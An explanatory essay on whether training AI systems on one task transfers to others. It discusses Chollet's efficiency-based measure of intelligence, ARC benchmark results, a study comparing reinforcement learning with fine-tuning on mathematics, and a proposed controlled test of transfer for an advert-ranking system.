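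## Whether training on one task improves others

Developers can raise a system's score on almost any single task by giving it more examples or building in more knowledge of the task. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that they can reach any level of skill this way, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence.

Chollet's simplest example is a program that stores situations from a video game in a table, each with a good move. When it meets a new situation, it finds the most similar one in the table and copies the move. With enough entries, this method could play almost any video game well, but a table built for one game would not help with another. Chollet thought OpenAI Five, which played the computer game Dota 2, had a similar weakness. It practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100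 characters. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

### Chollet's measure

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows, and what it experiences, into skill at new tasks. For one task, the core of his formula is

score = skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full version averages this over many tasks, weights each task by how much people value it, and allows for the different ways the system could be trained to the required skill.

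Generalisation difficulty, priors and experience are all measured relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program that one could derive from the untrained system. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, added up step by step. Generalisation difficulty is the share of that program that would still be missing if one had both the untrained system and the shortest program that handles every training example perfectly.

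Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the shortest good program for a new game is 1,000 bits long. Two learners each start with priors worth 100 bits, or 0.1 of that length, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.6 for both. The first learns the game from 300 bits of experience, so its ratio is 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The second needs to see the same facts several times before it learns them, so it uses 1,100 bits of experience and its ratio is 0.6 / (0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. Both then play equally well, but the first learner's ratio is three times as high.

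An advert ranker would score low on this measure even if its predictions were excellent. It needs an enormous amount of experience, and the generalisation difficulty is low because tomorrow's clicks are much like yesterday's.

Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a task. The result also depends on which tasks are included and how much each is valued. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one form of intelligence but questions whether it covers everything people mean by the word. Chollet would probably not object, since he offered his definition as useful rather than as the only true one.

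### The ARC tests

Chollet's practical substitute was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as "complete the symmetrical pattern" or "keep the shape that appears most often", turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker then gets one more starting grid and has to produce its matching grid exactly, in at most three attempts.

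Every puzzle has its own rule, and some puzzles stay private so that developers can't prepare for them. Chollet tried to design puzzles that require only the knowledge people have from birth or soon after, namely basic ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and shapes. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. Leading models scored below 1 percent on it at first.

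The table gives some of the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, the leaderboard of the foundation that runs the tests.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
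| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Until the summer, a model could do very well on the grid puzzles and very badly in the games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small still showed this gap in November. But the testing software may have caused some of the low scores. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that GPT-5.6 did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long history.

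The highest scores depend on such settings too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that with the standard software, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 percent. This reverses their order in the table.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to Chollet's formula than most benchmarks because it counts a player's actions, a rough measure of experience. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. In its best setup, at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of the levels, and about half as many on average.

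By that count, Astra learns a new game more efficiently than people do. But the count leaves out priors, which are the other half of the formula's denominator. Astra brought to each game whatever it had learned from an enormous amount of text and other training, and nobody has measured how much that was. In his 2019 paper, Chollet advised against using such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

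### What a narrow system can score on ARC

Some systems that only solve ARC puzzles also score respectably. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small Transformer that he trained from scratch on the puzzles in an hour and a half, using one graphics card. It solved 44 percent of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles but only 7 percent of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 35.7 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in the 2026 contest. The winning entry in 2025 scored 24 percent on the private puzzles, at $0.20 each, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

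These networks learn efficiently from little data, which is what Chollet wanted to encourage. But they can't answer a question or write a sentence, so a completely special-purpose system can get a middling ARC score. This supports an objection in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

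Four contest teams passed 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026, and the winner scored 91.25 percent. It is hard to say how much of such a score comes from the model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. The entry used a general-purpose language model, but Frieder attributes the result to many separate choices, including how several copies of the model checked solutions and kept notes on each game's rules. An engineer who knows the form of the test can build some of the intelligence into the system in advance, even without seeing the questions.

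The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in cost efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

In 2019 Chollet admitted he had not shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else. He compared his hopes for the test with the psychologist Allen Newell's hopes for computer chess in 1973, and said his might prove just as wrong. The models that now lead on ARC are also good at many other tasks, so his hopes have held up better than Newell's. But those models improved at nearly everything during the same months, so their ARC scores can't show whether learning one thing made them better at another.

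### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

To find out whether training on one task improves others, researchers have to change the training and see what happens. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) began by comparing more than 20 models whose developers had trained them further to reason, mostly on mathematics. Most had become much better at mathematics without improving as much on other tasks.

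The training method seemed to matter more than the model's size or design. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from the results of their own attempts, carried more of their gains over to other tasks. Models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which learn to reproduce worked solutions word by word, often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

These models also differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained separate copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned from long solutions written by a larger model, limited to those with the right final answer. Another learned by reinforcement from the answers alone. The table shows the percentage each got right.

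| Task | Before | Worked solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions about a passage, in conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
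| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Recognising invented facts | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone improved all eight other scores. The most striking result was in programming, where reinforcement learning raised the score by 11 points and the other method, using the same problems, lowered it by 8. That loss is an example of catastrophic forgetting, which Amazon's engineers also ran into with Alexa.

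### How much really transferred

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer in one number. They divide the gain on each test by the starting score, average these relative gains within a group of tests, and then compare the groups:

transferability index = 100 × average relative gain on other tasks / average relative gain on mathematics

The copy trained by reinforcement had an average relative gain of 176 percent on mathematics and 52 percent on the last four tasks in the table, so its index is 29. The index for the copy trained on worked solutions is −41.

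On the other four tasks (science, programming, planning and medicine), the copy trained by reinforcement learning has an index of 84, calculated from the scores in the table, though the paper reports 80. Nearly all of that comes from the planning test, where both copies rose from 10.7 percent to well over 60. The original model had probably been failing that test for some simple reason that almost any further training would fix, such as not giving its answers in the expected form. Without the planning test, the index falls to 15 for the copy trained by reinforcement learning and to about zero for the copy trained on worked solutions.

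The results for a third copy show how misleading the index can be. This copy learned from short solutions, and its average in mathematics rose only from 27.7 to 32.3. Its index for science, programming, planning and medicine was 741, by far the highest in the experiment, because the same jump in planning was divided by such a small gain in mathematics.

The experiment therefore found real transfer from reinforcement learning, but the headline figures overstate it. *Breaking Barriers*, by Hu, Zhu and colleagues, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, reached the more pessimistic conclusion that gains from reinforcement learning carried over inconsistently and sometimes disappeared in fields unlike the one used for training. The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Gains outside mathematics also varied widely in Huan and colleagues' results, from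 less than one point on following instructions to 55 points on planning, so the average depends largely on the choice of tests.

### Why the method of training matters

A model that learns from worked solutions has to imitate everything in them, including another model's writing habits. Huan and colleagues looked for this by comparing each trained copy's word choices with the original model's. When they asked for a resignation email to a boss, the word choices of the copy trained by reinforcement learning had shifted in only 14 places. Those of a copy trained on worked solutions had shifted in 158. Many of these shifts involved words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which are useful when checking a calculation but out of place in a short email.

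Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the successful solutions it could already write, so it changes the model less. This explains well why the copy trained this way forgot so little. It explains less well why the copy got better at programming, since a model that had not changed at all would not have improved. Perhaps training on mathematics taught it to work through a problem in steps and check the result, which also helps with programming.

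Even when the copies are trained on the same problems, reinforcement learning usually takes more computation, because the model has to write many attempts at each problem. Some of the difference between the copies could therefore come from the amount of training rather than the kind.

Before the experiment, Qwen3-14B-Base had learned from a huge amount of text, including code, science and medicine. Training on mathematics may have helped it use knowledge it already had. An advert ranker has no such knowledge, so these results are evidence about transfer within general-purpose models. They give little reason to expect that years of training on clicks would teach an advert ranker anything else.

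### A test for a company's narrow system

A company could run a similar experiment on its own product. Chollet sketched an earlier version in 2019, in which developers train a program on one game and an independent referee then tests it on variants the developers have never seen. The score depends on how much practice the program needs to reach a set level in each variant. For an advert ranker, the new tasks should differ from the original task much more than those variants differ from the original game. The experiment could go as follows.

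1. Before training starts, someone outside the product team chooses several unrelated tasks and keeps the questions secret.
2. The engineers make two identical copies of a network and fix the amount of computation that each will receive.
3. They train one copy to predict clicks. The other, the control, gets the same records with the clicks shuffled among them, so it processes the same kind of data but can't learn what makes people click.
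4. They give both copies the same small number of practice examples for each unrelated task, then test them. The engineers also have to attach the same new input and output layers to both copies, so that they can process the questions.
5. They repeat all this with several different starting networks, to find out how much the scores vary by chance.

In this made-up example, the scores before training are those of a copy that got only the practice examples.

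| Task | Before training | Control | Trained on clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks | 60 | 61 | 81 |
| Law questions | 40 | 45 | 46 |
| Arithmetic | 50 | 54 | 56 |
| Reading maps | 30 | 33 | 36 |
| Average of the three unrelated tasks | 40 | 44 | 46 |

Compared with the control, training on clicks added 20 points to the product task and 2 points to the average of the unrelated ones. The ratio of held-out gain to trained gain is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. Without the control, the ratio would have been 6/21, or 0.29, and most of the apparent transfer would have come from processing more data. With a similar control, Huan and colleagues might also have been able to explain the jump in planning in their experiment.

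The company should publish both gains along with the ratio, because a tiny gain on the product task can produce a huge ratio, as it did for the copy with an index of 741. It should also say how closely the held-out tasks resemble the product. If Meta tested GEM and counted Instagram and the Facebook feed as separate tasks, the ratio would probably be high, even though both involve adverts.

A single ratio of 0.10 would not mean much. If the ratio stayed near 0.10 through several versions of the ranker, the company would be getting a better ranker and little else. A rise to 0.3 and then 0.5 on tasks chosen in advance would be an early sign that the system was becoming general, even if it was still worse than a child at every unrelated task.

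The test would give evidence only about whether the system itself is becoming general, not about whether its methods or hardware will later be useful in another system. The Transformer that Google's researchers trained to translate in 2017 would probably have had a ratio close to zero for arithmetic or maps.

### What outsiders cannot check

Only the company can run the whole experiment, because only it has both the product's data and the untrained network. Outsiders can run part of it when a developer releases versions of a model from before and after a stage of training, which is how Huan and colleagues could compare so many models.

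Even then, they usually can't tell whether the first version had already practised a task they treat as held out. A private test set doesn't fully solve the problem. *ARC Prize 2025* warns of newer forms of contamination, in which a model has learned so much about a kind of test that it does well on questions it has never seen. *PotARCin* (2026) questions whether a model that produces the right grid in ARC-AGI-1 has learned a rule it can apply to closely related puzzles.

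Zuckerberg has said that training on code made Meta's language models reason more carefully about other subjects. To check this, an outsider would need a second Llama trained with the same amount of computation but without the extra code. Meta may well have trained such models, but it has no obligation to release them or to report experiments in which training on one task did not improve others.

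To convince outsiders of its result, a company could publish the list of held-out tasks and the computing budget before training began, and let an independent group grade the answers. It could do this without revealing the ranker or any user's clicks.
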